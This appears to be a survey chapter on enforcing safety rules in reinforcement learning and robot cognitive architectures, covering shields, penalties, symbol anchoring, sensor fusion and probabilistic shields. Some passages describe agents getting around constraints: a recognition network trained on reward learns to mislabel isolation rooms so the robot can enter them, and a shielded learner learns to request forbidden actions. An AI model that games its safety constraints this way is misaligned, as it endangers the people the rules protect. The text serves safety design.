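The supervisor changed the hungry policy's behaviour without retraining. It also changed no more than it had to, since Pac-Man ate about as many orange ghosts as before when only blue ones were forbidden. There were no violations in 100 games, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 violations per 100 games.

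The remaining violations, like the one in the corridor, happen because the supervisor checks only the next move. Pac-Man can walk into a position where every move breaks the rule, such as a passage with a scared ghost on either side. He can also reach a power pellet and a ghost in the same step, and the rule does not apply because the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move. Neufeld and colleagues used reports of each violation to find four such points in the maze, then added a rule to avoid them when a ghost is near. They did by hand what solving a safety game does automatically. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which rebuilt the supervisor with a different theorem prover, also added a rule against stopping where a ghost could run into Pac-Man.

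If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor scores each action by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, and allows only the actions with the highest score. If several tie, the policy chooses among them.

This lets the agent keep acting, but the score counts all rules equally. Suppose the hospital robot is in front of an isolation room when staff rush a bed down the corridor. Staying there breaks two rules, "do not block the corridor" and "do not delay emergency staff", while entering the room breaks only one. If no other rules applied, the supervisor would send the robot into the room, even if the hospital considers an infection far worse than a short delay. With an ordinary shield, the designer would have to resolve such a conflict beforehand, because a rule set that the agent cannot satisfy leaves no winning region.

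### Collision rules at sea

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, are a real set of rules of this type for ships. The drafters left them partly vague so that courts could interpret them, and some exceptions exist only in case law. In *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, Anthony Treloar, Varghese and colleagues used inductive logic programming to learn such rules from examples. They describe the work as preliminary and did not test a shield or a reinforcement learner.

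The first test was Rule 13, which applies when one ship overtakes another. The directions around a ship were divided into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees each. A ship is overtaking if it approaches from sectors 10 to 22, which lie behind the other ship. From two positive and three negative examples, the program learned a readable rule that was almost right, but its range began at sector 12 instead of 10.

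The error is small in degrees but could reverse the ships' duties. A ship that approaches from sector 10 or 11 is overtaking and must give way, but the learned rule would treat the encounter as a crossing. In a crossing, the ship with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way, which here is the ship in front. A shield that enforced the learned rule would guarantee only that the vessel follows the wrong rule. A person could spot the error by reading the rule, and more examples near the boundary would correct it.

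The sea rules also depend on a judgement that is hard to formalise. Rule 13 applies only if there is a risk of collision, and Anthony Treloar and colleagues have not yet defined their symbol for this risk. They note that a 1972 conference rejected a proposal to base the risk only on how close the ships would come to each other.

### Blocking compared with penalties

A designer could also leave every action available and subtract points for each violation. The agent may then learn to avoid violations several steps ahead without a model of the environment. In the corridor, it would drive into the isolation room a few times, lose points, and gradually lower its estimate of the value of speeding up at cell 0. A shield with a correct model prevents those first entries, which matters if the robot learns in a working hospital.

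The two approaches can share the same rules. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the Pac-Man supervisor during training to decide when to penalise the agent. Compliance was a separate objective from the game score, and she found the method worked regardless of the penalty's size.

When an agent learns from a single reward, the size of the penalty matters. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, trained neural networks on a different Pac-Man maze and subtracted points whenever an automaton detected a violation. They penalised violations because an earlier design that rewarded compliance could lead an agent to prolong the game to collect more rewards. To find a suitable penalty for eating a ghost, they ran 100 trials with values from 50 to 5,000. The best was 1,637 points,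 about eight times what a ghost is worth.

Agents trained without penalties by the two learning algorithms ate about 3.7 and 3.6 ghosts per game. Penalties cut these averages to 0.0089 and 0.0048, or roughly one ghost every 112 and 208 games. The averages come from 20 separately trained policies per algorithm and 10,000 games per policy, so they are much more precise than the supervisor's results. They show that penalties can work very well but remain a soft constraint. A hospital robot that passed an isolation room ten times a day and entered it at the lower rate would go in about once every three weeks.

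Penalties can also suppress behaviour that the rules permit. When the rules allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, one of the algorithms ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, down from 1.82. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that it had trouble telling the two apart. The supervisor avoided this problem because it read each ghost's colour directly from the game.

Penalties handle conflicts between rules more easily than shields do, because the agent can break one rule to keep another. In one test, Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before he scored 100 points, but also had to avoid eating any ghosts. A shield could satisfy both rules only by keeping his score below 100 for the whole game. With penalties that favoured the first rule, one algorithm broke it in about 4 per cent of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts, close to the one that the rule requires. With the same penalties, the other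 algorithm broke the first rule in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent.

Neufeld and colleagues also argue against giving important rules absolute priority. A self-driving car that put avoiding collisions strictly above everything else would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They instead compare policies by the sum

score/maximum score + Σᵢ b^w(i) × complianceᵢ

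where compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks rule i and falls as violations increase, and w(i) is higher for more important rules. A very large b gives the important rules almost absolute priority. With a moderate value, such as the 10 they used, a large improvement on a minor rule can outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one. That seems reasonable for traffic rules, but it is the kind of trade that a hard constraint exists to prevent.

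### Removing the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues state that a post-posed shield must stay active after training. Suppose the robot asks to speed up at cell 0, the shield makes it keep its speed instead, and the robot then earns 20 points for a handover. In one version of their method, the learner credits the 20 points to "speed up" as well as to "keep speed". It learns that asking for the forbidden action is rewarded, and without the shield it would end up in the isolation room two steps after speeding up. In the other version, the learner records a penalty for the rejected action, which discourages the request but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

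A learner behind a preemptive shield never tries the forbidden actions, so it has no experience of their consequences. If someone removes the shield, the learner's estimates for those actions will be starting values or guesses based on other situations. Alshiekh and colleagues did not test any of their agents with the shield removed, so their results do not show how often such an agent would break the rules.

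A developer who wants to run the network without a shield can try to prove that it doesn't need one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a method that starts from the same proof about physical motion. It searches the whole region covered by the proof for any state where the trained network would choose an action that the shield would block. If there is no such state, the network can control the car alone. Further learning would require a new check, whereas a shield's guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned.

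## How robots turn sensor readings into symbols

Production rules and shields act on labels such as "isolation room", but a robot's camera records brightness values, its laser scanner measures distances, and its bumper detects only contact. Software has to turn these readings into facts before any rule can match, and any mistake it makes becomes an input to the rules.

### From pixels to a fact

Suppose the hospital robot stops at the door of room 12 and takes a picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the picture is about 2.8 million numbers. The table shows a typical series of steps, with invented values, that turns these numbers into the fact "room 12 is an isolation room".

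| Step | Result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sign | A rectangle of 200 by 100 pixels | Everything around the sign, such as a nurse about to change it |
| Classify the sign | "Isolation room" 0.72, "ordinary room" 0.21, something else 0.07 | The picture, including any glare or dirt |
| Choose a label | "Isolation room" | The probabilities and the other candidates |
| Assign the label to a room | Room 12 has the label "isolation room" | Any doubt about where the robot is |
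| Store the fact | A chunk with the slots "room" and "type" | The time, the camera and the viewing angle |

The stored chunk would be the same if the network had given "isolation room" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.72, so no rule could treat the two cases differently.

The fourth step depends on the robot's estimate of its own position, not on the picture. If the robot is at room 13 but estimates that it is at room 12, it can read the sign correctly and still store a false fact about room 12.

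*How to use a cognitive architecture for a dynamic person model* (Sievers and Russwinkel) connects ACT-R to Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks with people. Pepper's software analyses a person's face and classes the person as calm or excited, and as positive, neutral or negative. A table then converts the six combinations into five moods. Calm and excited people with neutral expressions are both labelled "neutral", so the label loses the difference between them. The robot's program writes the mood directly into ACT-R's goal buffer, bypassing the visual module, and ACT-R's rules use it to choose what Pepper says. The paper presents the system as a proof of concept that had not yet been evaluated in detail.

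### Symbol grounding and anchoring

The program that runs the rules treats "isolation room" only as a string of characters. If a programmer replaced it everywhere with "G41", the robot would behave the same way, although a nurse reading the rules would not know what "G41" meant. A program can define each symbol through other symbols, but those definitions alone do not connect any of them to the world. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

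Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the meanings of hand-written symbols as "parasitic" on meanings in their designers' heads. They also make the practical objection that such symbols cannot capture the variety of real sensor data or adapt to an unfamiliar environment.

In *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018) think that Harnad's question starts from a mistaken picture of the mind. In their view, the brain probably contains no strictly discrete internal symbols, and the words people exchange differ in kind from a program's tokens. They also point out that a symbol's meaning can change over time and differ between communities. For example, one hospital ward might use "isolation" for patients who could infect others, while another uses it for patients whom visitors could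 infect. A robot that learned the word on the first ward might apply the wrong precautions on the second.

The safety proposal requires the label to be present whenever the room is an isolation room, and to stay with the right room. Engineers call this task anchoring. It is narrower than the philosophical question, which the proposal does not need answered. In *Adding a Cognitive Architecture to ROS 2 for Interactive Task Learning*, Lopitz, Sievers and Russwinkel define anchoring as obtaining symbolic knowledge from sensor data and maintaining the link between the two. They cite SAILOR, an anchoring framework for ROS 2, which is widely used software for connecting a robot's sensors, navigation and motors.

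Anchoring is hardest when an object leaves the robot's view. *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures* (Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn, 2013) gives the example of a coffee mug on an office desk. A vision system can track the mug while someone walks past it, but it cannot determine whether the mug is the same one that was there yesterday, because another office may have one that looks the same. If the robot knows that the door was locked overnight and nobody else had a key, it can infer that the mug is the same, but this requires memory and reasoning as well as perception.

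The hospital robot would face this problem with sample boxes. Suppose it stores the fact "box o7 is contaminated", leaves the laboratory and returns. If the vision system now labels the same box o9, a rule against carrying contaminated boxes no longer matches, and the robot picks the box up. If the vision system instead gives the label o7 to a clean box of the same shape, the robot will not carry the clean box and may treat the contaminated one as new.

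### Why standard ACT-R avoids the problem

ACT-R's developers built its visual module for psychology experiments on a computer screen. Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues explain in *ACT-R/E* that turning raw sensor data into percepts (descriptions of perceived objects) happens outside the architecture. The module sees only objects that a program displays on the screen, each with a position in screen coordinates. These coordinates make it almost impossible to model one object hiding another, or a scene that changes as the viewer moves.

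This is reasonable in an experiment, because the researchers know what is on the screen and want to study what people do with it. But it limits what a simulation can show about safety. If a designer tests the rule about isolation rooms in standard ACT-R, every sign arrives with its correct label, so the test can reveal a missing condition or a dangerous merged rule but can't show whether the camera would misread a sign.

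### Attaching perception to an architecture

Trafton and his colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed ACT-R/E (the E stands for "embodied") to let ACT-R control a robot. Its visual module accepts percepts from any number of external vision systems, which do the recognition. ACT-R/E stores positions relative to the robot's eye and receives a notice before the robot moves its eyes, head or body, which helps it distinguish the robot's movement from an object's. Movement commands go to a motor module that contains a model of the robot's body.

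When an ACT-R/E model attends to a percept, the architecture automatically links the percept to a symbol for its meaning. In standard ACT-R, modellers have to write rules for this. The automatic link saves work but removes a step that a designer could have inspected. If the vision system misidentifies an object, the production rules will not show where the error came from.

Trafton and colleagues tested models of four abilities on robots: following a person's gaze, playing hide and seek, resuming a task after an interruption, and working out what another person believes. In the interruption study, 22 people told a story to a robot and were interrupted. For half of them, the robot used an ACT-R/E model of memory to predict whether they had lost their place, and it reminded everyone who seemed to need help. In hide and seek, a robot with limited computer vision learned good hiding places from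 players' comments. When the researchers added unfamiliar objects, they supplied each object's size and opacity because the robot could not perceive them all. These tests are good evidence that the models resemble people and that people can work with the robots, but they do not measure how often a robot attached the wrong symbol to an object.

SS-RICS, the US Army Research Laboratory robot controller that Kelley and Avery based loosely on ACT-R, does more of the perception itself. *Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Robotic Intelligence Control System (SS-RICS) User's Manual* (Kelley, Avery and McGhee, 2017) describes a lowest layer of many small perceptual programs that run in parallel. Some find lines, corners and gaps in laser data, while others look for faces, colours or movement in camera images. These programs continuously send facts up to a production system, which matches them against its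 rules and goals. Above that is a long-term memory of general knowledge, such as the fact that apples are sweet. Commands travel down to the robot, and a human operator can override them with manual controls.

A user of SS-RICS can switch off any perceptual program that takes too much computing power. If that program reads door signs, the robot will stop receiving the label "isolation room". SS-RICS can also delete a fact when its activation falls below a set threshold, even if the fact is still true. If the label is lost in either way, a safety prohibition that depends on it would stop matching without warning.

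The manual documents recognition errors. One of its perceptual programs, a template matcher, searches an image for the region most like a stored picture. Some region always fits best, even when the object is absent, and the manual illustrates such a match with the caption "Pedantically boneheaded match of target that is not there". It also shows false detections of faces in good lighting. The production system handles a fact produced by such an error in the same way as a correct one.

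SAL replaces ACT-R's visual module with a network built in Leabra, an architecture of simulated neurons. The ACT-R part selects an object for the network to identify, and the network returns the object's identity as a symbol. Jilk and colleagues tested SAL in the video game *Unreal Tournament*. After an operator typed "find armor", the agent moved through the rooms, identifying objects from their images, until it found the armour and picked it up. ACT-R alone could not have recognised the images, and existing Leabra models could not have organised several minutes of searching.

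The test covered only part of the problem, because the agent received the objects' locations as ready-made symbols. The modellers also managed the training that linked images to names. Jilk and colleagues suggest that a later version could tell the network what to look for and let it select the best match in view. That would speed up the search, but the best match may still be a poor one, as the template matcher in SS-RICS shows.

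### Which system has the last word

Scheutz and colleagues asked whether a cognitive architecture should control the robot's software or run as one part of it. If every action has to wait for the next decision cycle, a robot may hit an obstacle while still reasoning about it. They therefore placed the cognitive architecture inside DIARC, a robotic architecture whose components run in parallel. They did this with ACT-R and with ICARUS, which organises skills in a hierarchy.

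Information crosses the boundary in both directions:

- DIARC sends percepts up, such as "object o7 is a doorway, 2 metres away, straight ahead". It can also send up new goals, including spoken instructions.
- The cognitive architecture sends down requests to watch for particular types of object, and DIARC then looks for them in the background. DIARC can also report hazards that nobody asked about.
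- The cognitive architecture sends down actions such as "stop" or "turn left". DIARC treats them as intentions, because an action with a higher priority may override them. For ICARUS, it reports whether each action is continuing, has succeeded or has failed.

This arrangement lets the robot react quickly, but it weakens a prohibition that exists only in the cognitive architecture. DIARC can start actions on its own, and the cognitive architecture may not be notified. If the hospital robot swerved to avoid a rolling bed, it could pass through the open door of room 12 even though no ACT-R rule had proposed entering. The prohibition can also fail if no rule requests that DIARC watch for isolation signs and DIARC does not report them as hazards, because the label will then never reach the cognitive architecture. A designer would have to put the prohibition in DIARC as well, or place a shield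 between all the software and the motors.

Scheutz and colleagues ran both combinations on a wheeled robot with a laser scanner. They switched off DIARC's own obstacle avoidance so the rules had full control. The robot explored an office, avoided furniture and people, and never collided with anything or got stuck. The evaluation was qualitative, but it shows that symbolic rules can drive a real robot in real time on a simple task.

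The rules in these tests treated the way ahead as clear when DIARC had reported no obstacle there. Laser scanners often miss glass, so a robot with this rule would drive into a glass door it failed to detect. Scheutz and colleagues suggest adding the time and the sensor's name to each percept, which would let the cognitive architecture check for failed sensors. A rule could then require a recent reading of clear space instead of relying on the absence of an obstacle report.

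### When position drift becomes a fact

In their 2026 experiment, Lopitz and colleagues used ROS 2 to connect a TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, to pyactr, a version of ACT-R written in Python. They divided the floor into a grid and placed real and fake obstacles on it. The robot could drive through the fake ones, but at first it had no information about which ones were fake. A standard planning algorithm found the shortest route, and ROS 2 handled the sensors and motors.

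ACT-R received the outcome of each encounter. The memory stored a grid cell as "solid" if the robot's bumper registered a collision there, and as "passable" if the robot passed through. ACT-R then influenced the choice of route. After three collisions, it switched to a cautious strategy that treated every unknown obstacle as solid.

Lopitz and colleagues report no further collisions after the switch, although the robot's routes became longer. On the way back, it took shortcuts through obstacles it had already identified as fake. The robot could therefore learn useful symbols by touching objects that no one had labelled in advance.

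The robot sometimes hit obstacles where its map showed none. The software assumed that each move covered exactly 30 centimetres and that each turn was exactly 90 or 180 degrees, but the wheels slipped and the errors accumulated. If each move fell just 1 centimetre short, the robot would be half a cell behind its estimated position after 15 moves, and it could then mark the wrong cell as solid when it bumped into something. Lopitz and colleagues found that the system misread some position errors as properties of obstacles because it could not represent uncertainty about where it was.

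Such an error can last, because the planner avoids any cell that the memory marks as solid and the robot gets no further evidence about it. The hospital robot would make an equivalent error if it read an "ordinary room" sign correctly but stored it under the wrong room number. That could allow it into an isolation room, which would be dangerous, whereas a wrongly blocked corridor would only delay it.

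### Symbols that a network learns for itself

In the systems described so far, people chose most of the symbols. Garnelo and colleagues wanted a network to discover its own symbols and pass them to a symbolic learner. They tested this in a simple video game in which a plus sign moves around the screen, gaining a point for touching a cross and losing one for touching a circle.

They first trained a small network on 5,000 random pictures of the game's shapes. The network learned to compress and reconstruct each picture without labels for the shapes. The program then found the pixels that activated the network most strongly and treated each as an object. It gave objects with similar activation patterns the same type, and gave a new type to any object unlike all earlier ones. The researchers set the similarity threshold by hand.

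Next, the program had to anchor each object from one picture to the next. It scored each possible match with

L = w₁ × 1/(1 + d) + w₂ × T + w₃ × 1/(1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability of changing from the first type to the second, and ΔN is the difference in the number of neighbouring objects. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were also set by hand. If each weight is one third and T is 0.9, an object one unit away with the same number of neighbours scores 0.8, while one three units away with one extra neighbour scores 0.55. The program would therefore treat the nearer object as the same one.

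Finally, reinforcement learning estimated the value of each move for each pair of object types, such as "plus sign near circle". The table shows what share of the objects touched were crosses, both for this system and for DQN, a neural network that learned directly from the pixels.

| Training and test | Learned symbols | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in a fixed grid | About 70% | 100% |
| Objects in random positions | About 70% | About 50%, no better than chance |
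| Trained on the grid, tested on random positions | About 70% | No better than chance |

The symbols helped the learner apply what it had learned to new layouts, because "plus sign near circle" means the same anywhere on the screen. The symbols were a disadvantage in the fixed grid, where DQN could learn a route that worked only in that grid. A person could also trace the system's choices more easily by looking up which pair of types had counted in favour of a move. But the pictures contained only three shapes on a plain background, and the researchers expected realistic images to need a much more capable network.

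Networks trained on many captioned photographs can now score how well a new photograph fits a written phrase, such as "a door with an isolation sign", even if they weren't trained specifically on hospital signs. A designer can therefore add a symbol by writing a phrase instead of collecting thousands of examples. People can read the phrase, but the network's weights still determine which photographs fit it.

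### How retraining changes a rule

Suppose the hospital's rule says "drive in only if the label is 'ordinary room'". If f is the recognition network and x is a camera image, the rule permits entry for every image in the set

{x : f(x) = "ordinary room"}

Retraining replaces f with a new function and so changes the set, although the text of the rule stays the same.

Retraining the network can make the robot more dangerous even if it makes the network more accurate. Suppose staff complain that the robot stays out of too many ordinary rooms, so developers retrain the network. They test both versions on images of 900 ordinary rooms and 100 isolation rooms.

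| Result | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rooms labelled "isolation room" | 27 | 5 |
| Isolation rooms labelled "ordinary room" | 3 | 10 |
| Correct labels overall | 97% | 98.5% |

The new network makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but more than three times as many dangerous ones. If the robot reaches ten isolation rooms a day, the rule will wrongly permit entry about once a day instead of about twice a week. A designer who compared the rule files before and after the update would find no difference. A proof that the robot never enters a room labelled "isolation room" would also remain valid, because it only covers rooms that the network gives that label.

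Reward could make this worse. In ACT-R, utility learning cannot override a condition in a rule. But suppose developers also use the 20 points for a handover to train the recognition network. When the network mislabels an isolation room as ordinary, the robot drives in and earns its points sooner, so training strengthens the weights that produced the error. The robot could then learn to get around a hard constraint without any change to its rules or utilities. Garnelo and colleagues' prototype avoided this problem because they trained its network on pictures before the game began, with no reward. More broadly, they propose that the whole system learn together, which would require a safeguard against this problem.

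Developers can reduce the risk by not using the delivery reward to train the recognition network and by treating each retrained version as a change to the safety rules. Before installing a new version, they can test it on a fixed set of door images and reject it if dangerous errors increase, regardless of its overall accuracy. They can also store the network's version with each fact, so that if the robot's memory mixes labels from the old and new networks, they can tell which facts need checking.

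A symbol's meaning can also change when the network stays the same. If the hospital introduces a new sign for isolation rooms, the old network may label those rooms "ordinary room" because its training data did not include the sign. Someone then has to retrain the network or give the robot another source, such as the hospital's current room list. The list avoids the camera's errors, but its accuracy depends on staff keeping it up to date.

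## How sensor reliability is lost or kept when rules are applied

A robot can track how reliable each sensor is while it works with measurements such as distances, but it usually loses this information when it turns the readings into symbols. Designers can keep the information by attaching probabilities to the symbols. However, a rule based on probabilities allows some violations, and it allows more than the designer intended if the probabilities are wrong.

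### Combining two measurements

Suppose the hospital robot measures its distance from the door of room 12. Its camera gives 2.0 metres and its laser scanner gives 2.3. The errors have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.4 metres for the camera and 0.1 for the laser. Ernst and Bülthoff (2004), in *Merging the senses into a robust percept*, describe the standard way to combine such readings. They define reliability as the inverse of the error variance, which is the standard deviation squared, and weight each reading sᵢ by its share of the total reliability:

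ŝ = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

The camera's reliability is 1/0.4² = 6.25 and the laser's is 1/0.1² = 100, so the laser gets 94 per cent of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.059 × 2.0 + 0.941 × 2.3 = 2.28 metres. Reliabilities add, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√106.25 = 0.097 metres, slightly smaller than the laser's 0.1 metres. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance.

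People combine their senses in much the same way. Ernst and Bülthoff describe an experiment in which participants judged the size of an object they saw and touched at the same time. Participants relied mostly on vision when the picture was clear and more on touch as visual noise increased, and the shift closely matched the formula's predictions. The noise level varied from trial to trial, so participants apparently adjusted the weights each time.

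### When the weights are wrong

The formula overstates the robot's precision if the two sensors tend to err in the same direction, for example because they share a shaky mounting. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weights give a standard deviation of about 0.108 metres, slightly worse than the laser alone. Combining correlated readings generally still helps if the weights account for the correlation.

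An unnoticed change in reliability does more damage. Suppose steam from a laundry room raises the laser's standard deviation to 1 metre. With the old weights, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.94 metres, but the robot still calculates it as 0.097. The camera alone would have given 0.4, and the correct weights 0.37.

Variance also does not reveal a constant error. A laser that overestimates every distance by 20 centimetres can still give very consistent readings, so it keeps its high weight.

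The robot should not average two readings when its sensors have probably measured different objects. If the laser beam passes through a glass door and hits a wall behind it, the laser might measure 5.0 metres while the camera still gives 2.0. The formula would put the door 4.8 metres away. But the readings differ by 3 metres, and the expected standard deviation of their difference is only about 0.41 metres, so the sensors have almost certainly measured different objects. Ernst and Bülthoff suggest that people may disregard one source when two disagree this strongly. A robot could check for such disagreement before averaging, and rely on the shorter distance until it resolves the conflict.

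### What a true-or-false symbol loses

The robot can store a standard deviation with each distance, but the bare label "ordinary room" doesn't include one. Speranzon, Debrunner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenge Problems in Developing a Neuro-Symbolic OODA Loop*, discuss this problem for autonomous systems that help fight wildfires. They describe the step from continuous values to discrete symbols as "necessarily lossy" and compare it to rounding.

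Suppose the robot has the rule "if this room is not an isolation room, drive in". Its recognition software judges 200 doors to be "not isolation", each with a 3 per cent chance of being an isolation room. This probability is calibrated, which means that about 3 in 100 such doors lead to isolation rooms. The robot follows the rule as written, drives through all 200 doors and enters about 200 × 0.03 = 6 isolation rooms. If the errors are independent, the chance that it enters none is only 0.2 per cent.

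In practice, the probability would differ from door to door. Perhaps 180 doors have clean signs and a 0.5 per cent chance each of leading to an isolation room, while 20 have dirty signs and a 25.5 per cent chance each. The robot would still enter about six isolation rooms, but about five of them would be behind the 20 doors with dirty signs. A rule could avoid those doors if it used the probabilities.

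### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose the hospital considers entering an isolation room 100 times as bad as waiting for a nurse. If waiting does 1 unit of harm and p is the probability that a room is an isolation room, entering does 100p units of harm on average. The robot should therefore enter only if 100p < 1, or p is below 1 per cent. More generally, the threshold is the harm of waiting divided by the harm of entering an isolation room.

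The table applies this to the 180 doors with clean signs and the 20 with dirty ones.

| Policy | Isolation rooms entered, on average | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enter all 200 rooms | 6 | 600 |
| Wait at all 200 doors | 0 | 200 |
| Enter only if the chance is below 1 per cent | 0.9 | 110 |

In ACT-R or Soar, the robot could store the probability with the label, and the designer could write the threshold into the conditions of the "enter" rule. The threshold is then a hard constraint, but it no longer forbids every entry into an isolation room and allows about one in 200 visits.

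People judge how bad an infection risk is compared with a delay. If the hospital considered it as bad as 1,000 delays, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent and the robot would wait at every door.

A second reading can bring the chance that a room is an isolation room below the threshold for entry, but only if its errors are independent of the first reading's. Suppose one room in ten is an isolation room, and reading the sign has lowered the chance for this room from 10 to 3 per cent. A second, equally informative and independent reading would lower it to about 0.85 per cent, and the robot could enter. But if the same glare affected both readings, the second adds nothing. The chance is still 3 per cent, so the robot should wait, but it would enter if it treated the readings as independent.

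The hospital's current room list would be a more independent second source, but it may contradict the camera. Speranzon and colleagues warn that a system with several sensors can end up with inconsistent symbols. If the robot has only labels, the designer needs a rule for these conflicts, for example that the robot waits whenever either source gives "isolation room".

### Why activation cannot stand in for reliability

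Activation in ACT-R mainly reflects how recently and how often the robot has used a fact, so it is a poor measure of whether the fact is true.

Suppose the robot read the signs on rooms 12 and 14 a minute ago. The sign on room 12 was clear, and the network gave "ordinary room" a probability of 0.995. Glare covered the sign on room 14, and the probability was only 0.6. If the robot has used each fact once, both have the same base-level activation. If it then retrieves the fact about room 14 ten times while planning a route, that fact becomes more active than the more reliable one about room 12, even though the robot has not looked at the sign again.

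Activation does not show the age of a reading either, because a robot that keeps using a week-old reading keeps it active.

Utilities do not solve the problem either, because the utility of "enter" reflects the rewards at all the doors where the rule has fired. It is therefore the same at a door with a 0.5 per cent risk as at one with a 25.5 per cent risk. A designer who wants rules to depend on reliability has to store the probability, the time and the sensor's name separately, and write the procedure that updates them.

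### How people weigh a symbol

People do not seem to treat a symbol as simply true or false. In *Combining symbolic cues with sensory input and prior experience* (Petzschner et al., 2012), 20 participants used a joystick to move through a virtual stone desert. The program stopped them after a certain distance, which they then tried to reproduce.

In one condition, a message before each trial labelled the distance "short" or "long". Short distances ranged from 5 to 13 metres and long ones from 11 to 19, so distances of 11 and 13 metres appeared under both labels. Participants had to learn what the labels meant in metres during the experiment, because the researchers did not tell them.

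The labels changed how far participants moved, even when the true distance was the same. Their responses shifted towards the middle of the announced range. This effect was similar to, but weaker than, the effect in a condition without labels where all the short distances came before the long ones.

Petzschner and colleagues fitted a model in which people combine their own measurement with the average distance for each label, taking into account how much they trust the label. The best fit gave the labels a reliability of 0.74, although the labels always matched the ranges the researchers had defined. The value for individual participants varied from 0.57 to 1.

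A simplified calculation shows how such a model works. (The original uses a logarithmic scale.) The two ranges have averages of 9 and 15 metres, and the fitted model gives people's own measurement about one third of the weight. For a measured distance of 12 metres and the label "short", the estimate is

⅓ × 12 + ⅔ × (0.74 × 9 + 0.26 × 15) ≈ 11.0 metres

With the label "long", it is about 13.0 metres. If people trusted the label completely, the estimates would be 10 and 14.

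A second model, which treats the label as an additional sensor reading, fitted the data equally well, so the experiment does not establish how people combine the information. It also does not show whether people notice when a label becomes less reliable, because the model uses one reliability for all trials. But both models weigh the label against other evidence, whereas a production rule that tests only the label ignores that evidence.

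### Shields that use probabilities

Sigma can keep the probability of a label and use it in its calculations. But in the earlier example, the learned value of entering the room outweighed an 80 per cent chance that it was an isolation room. The designer therefore also has to build in a penalty for the harm or set a limit on the risk.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that works with uncertain facts. A neural network supplies the probability of each fact, and a logic program calculates how likely each action is to be safe. In the paper's example, a car's sensors give a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead. If there is one, accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

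The shield then multiplies the learned probability π(a) of each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = P(safe | a) × π(a) / Σ_b P(safe | b) × π(b)

Suppose the robot's policy enters a room with probability 0.7 and takes a detour with probability 0.3. Entering is safe with probability 0.7, and the detour is always safe. Multiplying each action's probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for entering and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the detour. The shielded policy therefore enters with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.3) = 0.62.

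Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original, as long as the logic program's probabilities are right. But the improvement can be small, and here the chance of a violation falls only from 21 to 18.6 per cent. With the 1 per cent threshold, the robot would always take the detour, because entering has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe.

The shield is also a soft constraint whenever safety is uncertain, because it rules out an action only if the action has no chance of being safe. If the policy learned to enter with probability 0.99, the shielded policy would still enter with probability 0.986.

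To counter this, Yang and colleagues add a penalty during training that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe. Penalty weights between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best in their experiments, while a weight of 5 reduced the reward and often increased violations.

They tested the method in three simulated games. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids fires, in Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing the agent has to stay off the grass. For comparison, they trained agents without a shield and agents with an ordinary shield that rejects unsafe actions. The ordinary shield can only use definite facts, so it rounded each noisy sensor probability to 0 or 1. The table shows violations averaged over the two versions of each game, on a scale where 0 means none and higher numbers mean more.

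| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield, perfect sensors | Rejecting shield, rounded noisy readings | Probabilistic shield, perfect sensors | Probabilistic shield, noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Pacman | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Car Racing | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The probabilistic shield had the fewest violations on average and earned comparable rewards. These results do not support Yang and colleagues' further claim that rounding the sensor values harms safety, since the rejecting shield did about as well with rounded readings as with perfect sensors. The noisy sensors were more than 99 per cent accurate, so rounding discarded little information about uncertainty. The probabilistic shield's advantage probably comes mostly from its training method, which lets the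 agent learn from the safety of every available action, including those it does not take.

Many violations remained because the shield looked only one or two steps ahead. In Pacman, the violation score fell from 0.82 with one step to 0.65 with two and 0.57 with three. But the time for each evaluation rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and it reached 27 seconds with four steps.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same shield to longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. The agent learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to be safe from start to finish, so it does not need a full model of the environment. On one map of a simulated city, the shield reduced violations during training by 87 per cent compared with an unshielded agent choosing among the same manoeuvres. The experiments assumed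 correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they do not show how the method performs with unreliable readings.

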